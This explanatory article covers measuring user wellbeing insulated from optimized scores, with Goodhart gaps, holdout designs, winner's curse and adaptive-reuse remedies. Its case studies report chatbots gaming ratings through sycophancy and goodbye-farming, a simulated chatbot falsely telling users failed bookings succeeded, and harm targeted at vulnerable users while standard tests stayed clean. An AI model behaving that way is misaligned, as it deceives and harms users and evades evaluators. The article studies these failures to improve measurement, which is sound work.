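# Measuring user wellbeing where the optimized product cannot reach the measurement

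## How a wellbeing score can rise without wellbeing, and what insulation means

An insulated measure of user wellbeing is a survey or other measurement that a company does not use to train its product or to choose between versions of it, and whose timing, wording and respondents the product cannot influence. A company needs one when it uses its customers' own reports to improve its product. Companies that run AI chatbots and social media feeds collect many such reports, such as a thumb under a reply, a heart on a message, stars for a video, or an answer to a survey question about satisfaction with the service or with life. The optimized score is the figure that the company trains or selects its product to raise. When it rises, users may be better off, or they may only be giving more favorable reports, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

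### How user reports enter a product

Some of what users report becomes training data. Users rate only a small share of a chatbot's replies, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a person would rate any reply. The chatbot then writes replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Feeds use similar models. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which used surveys about individual posts or videos. Several platforms had built models to predict how people they hadn't surveyed would answer. One platform said its predictions usually had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so ranking content to raise the predictions may do little to improve the answers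 themselves.

Companies also use reports to decide A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to random halves of a group of users and compare the results. A pre-launch test typically runs for one or two weeks. A report can also serve as a launch criterion, meaning that staff release a new version only if the measured or predicted score does not fall.

Researchers at Meta used one signal for all of these purposes. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a reply and attach a heart, and about 0.1% of replies receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and then trained the chatbot on its scores alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, a moderate weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7% and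 a heavier weight raised it by 28%, from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using this score to help decide whether to release a new version, but only with other checks, because used alone it would mostly reward a positive tone. They call the heart a practical proxy and do not claim to optimize satisfaction or wellbeing.

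### The Goodhart gap

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. For a wellbeing score the damage has a natural size:

Goodhart gap = gain in the optimized score − gain in true wellbeing

An insulated measure may uncover all of this gap, some of it or none, and the part that it uncovers is

share revealed = (gain in the optimized score − gain in the insulated measure) ÷ Goodhart gap

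Suppose a company tunes a companion chatbot for six months, and the average wellbeing rating that users give inside the app rises by 0.30 standard deviations (SD), a little under a third of the typical spread between people. An insulated survey that asks the same question shows a rise of 0.15 SD, while users' true wellbeing rises by only 0.05 SD. The Goodhart gap is then 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 SD. Comparing the two measures reveals 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 SD of that gap, or 60%. The remaining 0.10 SD stays hidden because it inflates both measures equally. These figures are on the high side, since changes to a feed's ranking typically move broad measures such as general wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

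The company in the example knows the 0.30 and the 0.15 but not the 0.05, because nobody observes true wellbeing directly outside a simulation. It can therefore calculate the numerator of the fraction but not the share. The numerator is a lower bound on the gap as long as the insulated survey does not understate the gain in wellbeing. The survey could understate it if respondents had forgotten a real benefit by the time the survey arrived. If they showed a gain of only 0.02 SD, the formula would give a share of 112%, and the company would think its product worse than it was. The comparison can also mislead if the two measures ask different questions. People's opinion of a chatbot changes more easily than their satisfaction with life, so subtracting one from the other will show a gap even if nobody has gamed the score.

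The missing number is available in a simulation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of a human judge and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. They then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues treated the difference between the two scores as a sign of how much the language model was exploiting its reward model. This difference is the closest precursor to the Goodhart gap. How large it grows in practice is a separate question.

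The fall in the judge's score matters for the formula because the gain in true wellbeing can be negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large discrepancies between measure and goal are. Where they are common enough, the highest scores belong mostly to cases in which the measure is badly wrong. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the consequence is that, past some point, selecting for still higher scores lowers the expected true value. If true wellbeing in the example had fallen by 0.05 SD, the gap would have been 0.35 SD, larger than the whole rise in the score, and the same insulated survey would have revealed 43% of that gap.

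### Five routes from product to score

A product trained on certain people's ratings learns their quirks as well as what is true of users in general. Hearts on Meta's chatbot clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so the reward model learned mainly what pleases people who use a chatbot in those ways. Machine-learning researchers address this problem by holding back data. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of their 100,000 comparisons out of training and used them to test the reward models.

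A product can raise its score by creating the moments or settings in which people tend to give high marks. Meta's users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to get a heart. After training on hearts, the chatbot said "bye" more often. The word appeared in 0.72% of replies before this training, in 2.0% when hearts were given a moderate weight, and in 2.8% when they were given a heavier one. With the heavier weight, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the heavier one. Han and colleagues think that a more cheerful tone was the main change, so the goodbyes probably explain only part of the extra hearts.

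Wording is part of the setting too. Participants in the platform workshop had often found that asking whether a post makes you angry got significantly different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. They also struggled to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. Timing may matter most when people want advice about their lives. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that in such cases the reply a person wants to hear often differs from the reply that serves them later. Experiments that collect both early and later ratings can test this claim.

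An average wellbeing score can rise because the group of people answering has changed, even if nobody's rating has. Suppose half of a hundred users rate their wellbeing at 8 and half at 4, for an average of 6. If twenty of the users who answered 4 leave, the average among the remaining eighty is 6.5. Some platforms ask about a session at the start of the next one, so people who never come back never answer. Voluntary signals are even more exposed to this problem, since only one reply in a thousand gets a heart, and only from users who choose to give one.

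**People choosing product versions by the score.** This route runs through the staff, and keeping the answers out of the training data does not close it. Suppose that a team tests many versions and keeps the one with the highest score. Part of the winner's lead is luck. In the simplest model that Gao and colleagues discuss, where real differences and chance errors are independent and both follow the bell curve,

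expected true lead = measured lead × (variance of real differences ÷ (variance of real differences + variance of chance errors))

If chance contributes as much variance as real quality does, a version that scores 0.10 SD above average is really 0.05 SD above it. Selection also favours versions that do well by the other routes, whether or not anyone intends it. Cunningham and colleagues describe objectives at several levels: weights in a ranking formula, launch tests, team goals over six to twelve months, and company-wide targets. A score used at any of these levels can influence the product. Staff can also select questions as well as versions. Some platforms tried different wordings to find ones that correlated with their existing quality measures.

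**Changing the respondent.** The person answers honestly and would give the same answer to anyone, but the product has changed the person. A user may come to depend on a chatbot's reassurance, or may adopt a different reporting standard, which is how people translate how their life is going into a number. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, collect research on how repeated use can shape the way people think, learn and relate to others. They suggest, for example, that an AI companion that rarely shows anger or needs of its own may lower a user's tolerance for the demands of human relationships. Much of that literature describes what may happen, and Denton and colleagues do not treat training on short-term ratings as the only cause. Even without proven harm, a lasting shift in how people answer matters for measurement because it affects every survey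 they fill in.

### Which design cuts which route

Two of the designs have confusingly similar names. Held-out users get the same product as everyone else, but the company does not use their answers to train or tune it. A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of people who do not get a product change. Comparing held-out users with the rest tests whether a gain extends beyond the people whose answers shaped the product. Comparing a holdout group with the people who received the change tests whether the change caused the gain, rather than the season, the news or a shift in who signs up. A company can use either design without the other. If its chatbot has learned to ask for ratings when users are cheerful, comparing users with a holdout group will correctly show that the new version caused the higher ratings, even if users' wellbeing has not improved.

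There are three other designs. A delayed follow-up is a survey sent days, weeks or months after the use it covers. In an outside survey, a body other than the product's maker sets the sample, questions and timing. A firewall is a set of rules that keep the people who tune a product from controlling the measurement used to judge it or seeing that measurement in detail.

| Design | Fitting the people measured | Moment and setting | Who answers | Choosing versions by the score | Changed respondent |
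|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out users | Cut | Open | Open | Cut while nobody chooses versions by their answers | Open |
| Holdout group | Open | Open | Partly cut: the groups start alike, so unequal losses show up | Partly cut: new data after the choice expose lucky winners | Open |
| Delayed follow-up | Open | Cut, if the survey arrives outside the product | Open | Open | Open |
| Outside survey | Mostly cut | Cut | Partly cut: some invited people still do not answer | Partly cut: the company can still choose by published results | Open |
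| Firewall | Partly cut: answers stay out of training | Partly cut: tuners cannot reword or retime questions | Partly cut: tuners cannot pick the sample | Cut | Open |

These designs can be combined. An outside body working behind a firewall could close most of the first four routes by surveying held-out users a month after use. In the invented example, such a survey would show the gain of 0.15 SD, and the 0.10 SD it missed would have come from changed respondents.

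### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It withdrew the update within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

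The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company ran an A/B test of the update with a small number of users, and the results looked good. Its A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so OpenAI was judging the new model partly by the same kind of rating that had helped train it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, cites four employees who said that users in the test preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return daily.

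Some expert testers, who try each model by hand before launch, reported that the new model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company had to weigh the testers' impression against favourable numbers. It relied on the numbers and launched the model. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour fell short, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

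An insulated measure might have caught part of this. OpenAI could have written to people in the A/B test a week or two later, outside ChatGPT, and asked whether the advice they received had held up. Approval based on the pleasure of the moment would have had time to fade, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train the model would not have affected the result. This would have given a warning only if OpenAI had waited for the answers, because the update was withdrawn less than a week after rollout.

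An insulated wellbeing survey would probably have missed other parts of the problem. Users who took flattery for insight might have told any interviewer that the chatbot was doing them good. Severe harm to a few people barely changes an average, especially in a small test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version, to which OpenAI returned, was also among those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. Comparing the update with that version would therefore have shown only the effect of the additional flattery. A person reading the replies could have identified the fault, but a survey score could not have shown what it was. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives wellbeing figures for the update's users, so the case shows high ratings for a model that OpenAI soon judged to be bad, but not the size of any Goodhart gap.

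Insulation lets a company detect a gap between its optimized score and users' wellbeing, but does not by itself close that gap. A company that sees an insulated measure lag behind its optimized score still has to retrain the product, hold it back or withdraw it. If it instead tries version after version until the insulated measure also rises, it has made that measure a second target. Testers' unease gave OpenAI a warning from outside its metrics, but it launched anyway. After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over model behaviour problems based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good.

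## Held-out users, and how repeated use wears them out

Held-out users are the cheapest of the five designs, because the company already has the people and can ask them the same questions as everyone else. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before any tuning, the company assigns each user at random to a tuning group or a held-out group and keeps that assignment fixed.
2. It trains the reward model, or any other predictor of satisfaction, only on ratings from the tuning group, and tunes the product with it.
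3. It gives the tuned product to both groups.
4. It asks both groups the same question in the same way and compares how far each group's average has risen.

If the average rises by 0.30 SD in the tuning group and by 0.24 SD in the held-out group, about 0.06 SD of the tuning group's gain came from fitting the product to particular people. The held-out answers also test the reward model. If it captures what makes a reply good, it should predict new people's ratings almost as well as those of the people it was built on.

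The main drawback of holding out users is the loss of training data, which matters when ratings are scarce. At the rate users heart replies on Meta's chatbot, a held-out group must receive a million replies to produce about a thousand hearts. The held-out users themselves lose little.

### Splitting by person

Splitting the data by conversation is easier for a company than splitting it by user, but it puts most regular users in both the training set and the test set. What the predictor learns about those users in training then helps it in the test.

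Raters differ in ways unrelated to the reply; some give five stars to nearly everything. Suppose such habits account for 40% of the variance in ratings, the quality of the reply for 10%, and chance for the rest. A predictor that recognizes people by their topics and phrasing, and has learned how generously each one rates, could reach a correlation of √0.40 = 0.63 with test ratings from the same people without any information about what makes a reply good. With new people, its correlation would be about zero. Testing on the same users also inflates the product's own score. If one user gives top marks whenever the chatbot praises her poems, and tuning makes the chatbot praise her poems, her held-out conversations will show a gain too.

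Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, split one dataset by user and another by query. They predicted how people would rate, on a five-point scale, the AI summaries that a search engine shows above its results. Their larger dataset held 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, and they kept all of a user's queries on the same side of the split. The choice of split hardly mattered for this dataset, because the average user contributed 1.2 queries. Their laboratory dataset held 554 queries from 31 people, and they split it by query, testing on each fifth of the data in turn. The average participant contributed 18 queries, about 14 of which would have been in the training data each time. The laboratory results may therefore overstate how accurate the trained methods would be with new people. This doesn't undermine the main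 comparison, because Wang and colleagues' own method did better without being trained on the laboratory data.

Han and colleagues at Meta split their heart data by time and tested the reward model on 5,000 conversations from after the last training example. The model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Splitting by time keeps later data out of training, but someone who often gives hearts can still appear in both periods.

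The same problem affects the margin of error in a live test. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, but they calculated the uncertainty as if every prompt came from a different person. One person's reactions tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. For the version with a moderate weight on hearts, the 95% confidence interval for the increase ran from 0.7 to 18.7 hearts per 100,000 replies. If the standard error were 10% larger, that interval would include zero. The interval for the 28% increase under the heavier weight would still exclude zero after a much larger correction.

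### Errors that a split can and cannot expose

Leaving chance aside, the two groups' scores are made up as follows:

gain in the tuning group = true gain + bias shared by all raters + error specific to the tuning group

gain in the held-out group = true gain + bias shared by all raters

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only the specific error, which is 0.06 SD in the example above. If the true gain is 0.05 SD, another 0.19 SD is shared bias, which appears equally in both groups.

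Specific error occurs in deployed chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta improved its social chatbots over many versions, using reward models and A/B tests to raise engagement. One reward model was trained on user traffic and another on internal traffic. Version 12's win rate passed 70% according to the user-traffic model, but engagement fell in the live test and the two reward models diverged sharply. The developers concluded that they had fitted the version too closely to the traffic behind the user-traffic model. Engagement is not wellbeing, but the check works the same way. A second signal, from different people, showed that the first had stopped being informative.

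A liking for agreement is the clearest case of shared bias. People who enjoy hearing that they are right will reward a flattering reply whether or not the company trains on their ratings. Han and colleagues found several such biases in their reward model. It gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely react warmly to being refused, and it did poorly at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. Filtering out the training examples that penalized safe behavior helped only marginally, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counter the bias. The violation rate in their safety tests still rose from 11.4% to 12.8% with the moderate weight on hearts.

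Held-out users would have approved of this chatbot. The reward model's average score rose by 18% with the moderate weight and 33% with the heavier one. Hearts in live conversations rose about half as much with the moderate weight and nearly as much with the heavier one. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the scores came from a fixed set of prompts, but much of the predicted gain clearly carried over to new conversations. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

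The heart's link to longer-term behavior also doesn't show whether users benefited. Han and colleagues chose it partly because users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. That is a correlation with retention, and people who come to depend on a chatbot also return to it. A company can expose a shared bias only by changing what it asks or when it asks, not by asking different people.

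### Behavior aimed at a few users

Even without a shared bias, an average over held-out users can hide serious harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced such harm in a simulation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model with safety training, and had another language model play the users and rate the replies from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on these, and repeated the cycle with new conversations.

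The chatbot gave therapy-like support, booked tickets, advised on risky decisions and discussed politics. When harmful behavior could raise the ratings of all the simulated users, it appeared within a few rounds. For instance, the chatbot told users that a booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed, because they could not see the failure.

For the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that they gave high ratings to harmful replies, such as encouragement of gambling or drug use. These users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The remaining users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged their harmful habits and treated the other 98% appropriately. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

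The chatbot distinguished gameable users from others even without an obvious cue. In one variant, the profiles differed only in favorite color, with red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the harmful behavior emerged faster than with profiles that mentioned gullibility. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could infer the user's type only from the conversation itself. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

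A fresh sample of users would not have fixed this. Williams and colleagues generated about 128,000 opening situations and never repeated one in training, so the chatbot was always responding to new users. The harmful behavior also spread to kinds of problems they had left out of training. The chatbot would have treated gameable users in a held-out group the same way, and they would have given it the same high ratings.

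Suppose a chatbot lowers the wellbeing of 2% of its users by 0.5 SD and leaves everyone else unaffected. The average falls by 0.01 SD. A held-out sample of 1,000 people would include about 20 harmed users, and the standard error of its average would be about 0.03 SD, three times the effect. Surveying every user would remove the sampling error, but the average would still rise if the other 98% gained 0.02 SD. And if harmed users report feeling better because the chatbot tells them what they want to hear, their answers raise the average.

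A company that knows who is at risk can sample those people separately. Among 500 users who show signs of dependence, the standard error is about 0.045 SD, so a fall of 0.5 SD would be easy to detect if users reported it honestly. This approach would not work for the favorite-color variant, because no one would think to survey people who like red. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations of the kind the model was trained on. In their experiments, a language model acting as judge could recognize open encouragement of harmful habits, but it often missed subtler steering, such as talking a user out of a booking that the assistant could not complete.

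The experiment had no real users, and parts of it were deliberately artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behavior under the same training. The study shows that training on ratings can produce targeting, but it does not estimate how often commercial chatbots do this.

### Choosing the best version

So far the company has measured a single finished product. If it instead builds many versions and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that score becomes a target. Each choice carries some information about the held-out users into the product, because versions that happen to suit those users are more likely to be kept.

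Research on language models offers a measure of this selection pressure. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, compares the replies kept with the replies the model would give without selection:

selection pressure = log n − (n − 1)/n

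The logarithm is the natural one. We can derive the formula by ranking all possible replies from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random reply is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, so its density is 1 throughout. The best of n replies has density n × u^(n−1) at rank u. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between these densities, averaged over the replies kept. That equals log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

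The derivation assumes that replies never tie. If all n replies are identical, for instance, selection changes nothing. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) reaches the same bound by a different method. The formula applies to product versions to the extent that they resemble independent draws from what the team might have released anyway.

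Statisticians call the luck in a winning score the winner's curse. Suppose 20 versions have no effect, and the company measures each one's gain with a standard error of 0.02 SD. On average, the highest of the 20 estimates will be 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the best version will appear to gain about 0.037 SD.

| Versions compared | Selection pressure | Apparent gain of the best version when none has any effect |
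|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.011 SD |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.023 SD |
| 20 | 2.05 | 0.037 SD |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.050 SD |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.065 SD |

These false gains are as large as the real effects of many ranking changes. They arise even in fairly large surveys, since a standard error of 0.02 SD requires about 5,000 answers for each version and another 5,000 for its comparison group. The table assumes independent errors. If all 20 versions share one comparison group, they also share part of the error, which cannot affect which version scores highest, and the best version's apparent gain falls to about 0.026 SD.

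According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), the bias is typically larger when measurements are noisier or the threshold for selecting a version is higher, and smaller when the true effect is larger. Wellbeing surveys are prone to this bias because people's answers are noisy and the effects are small.

The size of the winner's curse also depends on what the company wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimate and its own true value from the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best version available. If the winner's estimated gain is 0.06 SD and its true gain is 0.03 SD, while another version would have delivered 0.05 SD, the first gap is 0.03 SD and the second is only 0.01 SD. The first gap is the relevant one for judging whether users are better off, and here it means the company has claimed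 twice the benefit its users received.

When a team adds up the measured gains from its successful experiments, it adds up the errors too. *MUSE* (2025) summarizes Lee and Shen's 2018 work on how counting only the statistically significant experiments inflates estimates of their total impact. A team that ran the 20-version contest every month and added up the winners' measured gains would claim a total gain of more than 0.4 SD in a year in which nothing had changed.

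Measuring the winner again on new people removes the luck from its score, but not any bias those people share with the original raters. If the 20 versions differ in how much they flatter, the winner will probably be among the more flattering ones, and new raters will like it for the same reason.

### The reusable holdout

The table also assumes that the team fixes its versions in advance. Staff who see the scores usually use them to design the next version, and this adaptive reuse can do far more damage than picking one winner from a fixed list.

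Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 records each. Every record had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a minimum size, then combined the 500 strongest into one predictor. The predictor appeared to be right over 63% of the time in both sets. Each attribute was only weakly correlated with the label, and only by chance, but the analyst had selected 500 whose chance correlations had the same sign in both sets, so together they made the predictor look accurate. A team does much the same thing when it improves a satisfaction predictor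 by checking one feature after another against the same held-out users.

As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can use the training data freely but sees the held-out data only through the algorithm's answers. Before the first question, someone sets a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget. Each question then goes through these steps:

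1. The analyst submits a quantity to estimate, such as the share of ratings that a new predictor gets right.
2. The algorithm calculates that quantity in both samples and compares the difference with the threshold, to which it has added noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, the algorithm returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two samples roughly agree, and the budget stays as it was.
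4. If the difference is above the noisy threshold, the algorithm returns the held-out figure with some noise added and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 0.04 and the budget is ten looks at the held-out sample. If a predictor is right 71% of the time in the training sample and 70% in the held-out sample, the analyst would usually be told 71%, without using a look. If a later predictor scores 78% and 69%, the analyst would be told a figure near 69% and have nine looks left. The noise prevents the analyst from working out the held-out answers by asking many slightly different questions.

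In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the held-out set and reported accuracy to within about 0.04. In a second experiment, in which 20 attributes carried real information, the analyst still found a good predictor. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out sample, as long as the number of questions that use up the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative for a wider class of hypotheses, treats this limit on questions that use up the budget as the method's main weakness.

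The practical limits are tighter for wellbeing surveys. With 100 questions, a budget of one, 95% confidence and a tolerance of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the theorem requires about 5.5 million held-out users. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's values for direct use, and their experiments used 10,000 records and looser settings. But even their threshold of 0.04 is coarse. If the standard deviation between people is a fifth of the scale, 0.04 equals 0.2 SD, and the algorithm would usually return the tuning group's inflated figure when the discrepancy was smaller than that. To detect differences of 0.05 SD, a company would need a threshold of 0.01 or less, much less noise and correspondingly more respondents.

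The budget also runs down fastest when the company most needs it, because if tuning has raised the tuning group's scores well above everyone else's, the gap between them will exceed the threshold on nearly every question.

### Simpler limits on reuse

The most direct remedy is to use new people for each important decision. A company with 60,000 held-out users could divide them into 12 sealed batches of 5,000, open one batch per decision and then move its members into the tuning group, where their ratings become useful as training data. Each measurement would be less precise, with a standard error about 3.5 times that from all 60,000 people. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* similarly notes that repeating experiments on a large scale overcomes the winner's curse but costs too much to be routine.

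A company can also reveal less each time it tests a version on held-out users. Dwork and colleagues describe a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which answers only yes-or-no questions about the held-out data and limits both the total number of questions and the number of times the rarer answer can occur. A launch test could work similarly, with staff learning whether a version passed but not its score, and the series ending at the first pass. Until then, staff learn only that every earlier version failed, which gives them little to fit the next one to. If a version with no effect has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, a series of at most 20 such versions has at most a 2% chance of producing a false pass, however staff choose each new version. This bound depends on enforcing the limit of 20 through rules that staff cannot waive.

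Such a strict bar will also reject real improvements. With a standard error of 0.02 SD, a version must show a gain of at least 0.062 SD to pass at the 1 in 1,000 level. A version that truly raises wellbeing by 0.05 SD would pass only about 28% of the time. Evaluators would need more respondents for each test or fewer versions in the series to raise that share without admitting more false passes.

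## Randomized holdout groups

Held-out users have the same tuned product as everyone else, so their answers cannot show how users would have done without the tuning. To find that out, a company can keep a small random share of users on the old version as a holdout group and survey them along with the rest.

Companies often assign people with a hash, a calculation that turns a user ID into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same ID. Suppose the number runs from 0 to 999 and everyone below 10 goes into the holdout group. About 1% of users then keep the old version. New users land in one group or the other when they sign up and stay there as long as they keep the account, though someone who opens a second account gets a second draw. The survey then gives

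effect of the change = average answer with the new version − average answer in the holdout group

Because chance alone decides who keeps the old version, subtracting one group's results from the other's removes the influences they share. Differences in how the two versions collect answers remain, so the company has to send both groups the same questions on the same dates, preferably outside the product.

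### One feature, many launches, or a feature withdrawn

The narrowest holdout withholds a single feature from some users after its A/B test has ended. According to *SQR* (2018), a guide to releasing features in stages, companies often run such holdouts for a long time and end them without learning anything. The guide recommends them mainly when people's responses to a feature are likely to change over time, for instance because the feature takes a while to discover.

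A cumulative holdout withholds every launch in some part of the product from a group of users, often for six months or a year. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?*, which promotes the company's testing software, gives the usual size as 1–5% of users. The difference between this group and other users reflects the combined effect of those launches, so it cannot show which ones helped or harmed.

Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its new ranking for "meaningful social interaction" with a six-month holdout group, and found no difference in general wellbeing. If the two groups were of equal size, the survey would probably have detected a difference of about 0.02 SD. A holdback test the same year found that the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, so it slightly improved people's opinion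 of the product, apparently without changing their wellbeing. Some teams also have goals defined as a difference from a holdout group, which makes the comparison itself a target.

In a reverse experiment, a company takes a feature that everybody has and withdraws it from a few randomly chosen users. It can do this years after launch, when no original holdout group exists. Instagram did something similar when it hid likes. People reported 2% less negative social comparison, but general wellbeing did not change. Facebook came close to this design with its "minimal integrity holdout", a random group whose feeds used fewer of the ranking terms that demote clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

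Withdrawing a feature does not always undo the effect of introducing it. Someone who has grown used to a companion chatbot may feel worse for weeks after losing it, even if they would have been better off never having had it. A short experiment that removes a harmful feature could therefore make it look valuable.

### Why separate gains can add up to too much

Suppose a company launches ten changes in a year, and its A/B tests show an average wellbeing gain of 0.012 SD per change. The team adds these up and reports a total gain of 0.12 SD. A survey comparing users with a holdout group that received none of the changes shows a gain of only 0.04 SD. In this example, the shortfall has three causes.

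| Component | SD |
|---|---|
| Sum of the ten measured gains | 0.12 |
| Luck in the winning tests (the winner's curse) | −0.03 |
| Gains that faded after the tests ended | −0.03 |
| Overlap between changes | −0.02 |
| Total effect, which the holdout estimates | 0.04 |

With a standard error of 0.02 SD, the company could rule out a gain of 0.12 SD but could barely distinguish a gain of 0.04 SD from zero.

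How much overlap inflates the sum of test results depends on how the company runs its tests. Suppose two features each raise wellbeing by 0.03 SD alone but by only 0.04 SD together, because both relieve the same boredom. If the company tests them at the same time on separate small groups, each test shows 0.03 SD and the sum is 0.06 SD. If it launches the first feature before testing the second, the second test shows only 0.01 SD, and the sum is the correct 0.04 SD. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* describes simply adding the results as common practice, on the grounds that experiments run independently and their effects are small.

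Spotify reports, without giving figures, that its holdout groups have revealed cases where features that each tested positive had a negative combined effect. It attributes this to interactions between features shipped at different times. But a test of the later feature already includes any immediate interaction with features that are live. For the combined effect to be negative, the harmful interaction must have taken longer to develop than the tests ran, the tests must have overlapped, or some of the measured gains must have been due to chance or short-lived. Effects can also grow after a test ends, in which case the sum of the test results will be too low.

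### Facebook's no-ads holdout

In the best-documented long holdout, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of ads in their newsfeeds since 2013. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to the people who see them. Facebook assigned people to groups by hashing their user IDs when they joined, so people in the no-ads group had never had ads in their feeds, though they could still see a few elsewhere on the site.

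Between 25 March and 7 April 2022, Facebook invited users in 13 countries to a survey through a prompt at the top of their newsfeeds. Each respondent got one random offer of $5 to $100 to give up Facebook for a month. Respondents were told that some of those who accepted would receive the offer for real, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Facebook later emailed 381 people their offers. Of these, 170 accepted, and 113 stayed off Facebook for the month and received the money.

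| Stage of the survey | People |
|---|---|
| Facebook sent an invitation | 9,623,178 |
| Saw the invitation | 1,227,191 |
| Started the survey | 108,679 |
| Answered the question on terms and conditions | 63,790 |
| Agreed to the terms | 57,179 |
| Answered the offer | 53,166 |
| Entered the analysis | 53,083 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of people who rejected each amount and used it to estimate the median, the offer that half would refuse. The median was $31.95 in the no-ads group and $31.04 in the group with ads. The difference of about 90 cents was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from $3.06 less with ads to $1.25 more. The minimum detectable effect, 2.8 times the standard error, was $3.18 a month, or about 10% of the median. The standard error was therefore about $1.14, so a true difference of $2 would more likely than not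 have gone undetected.

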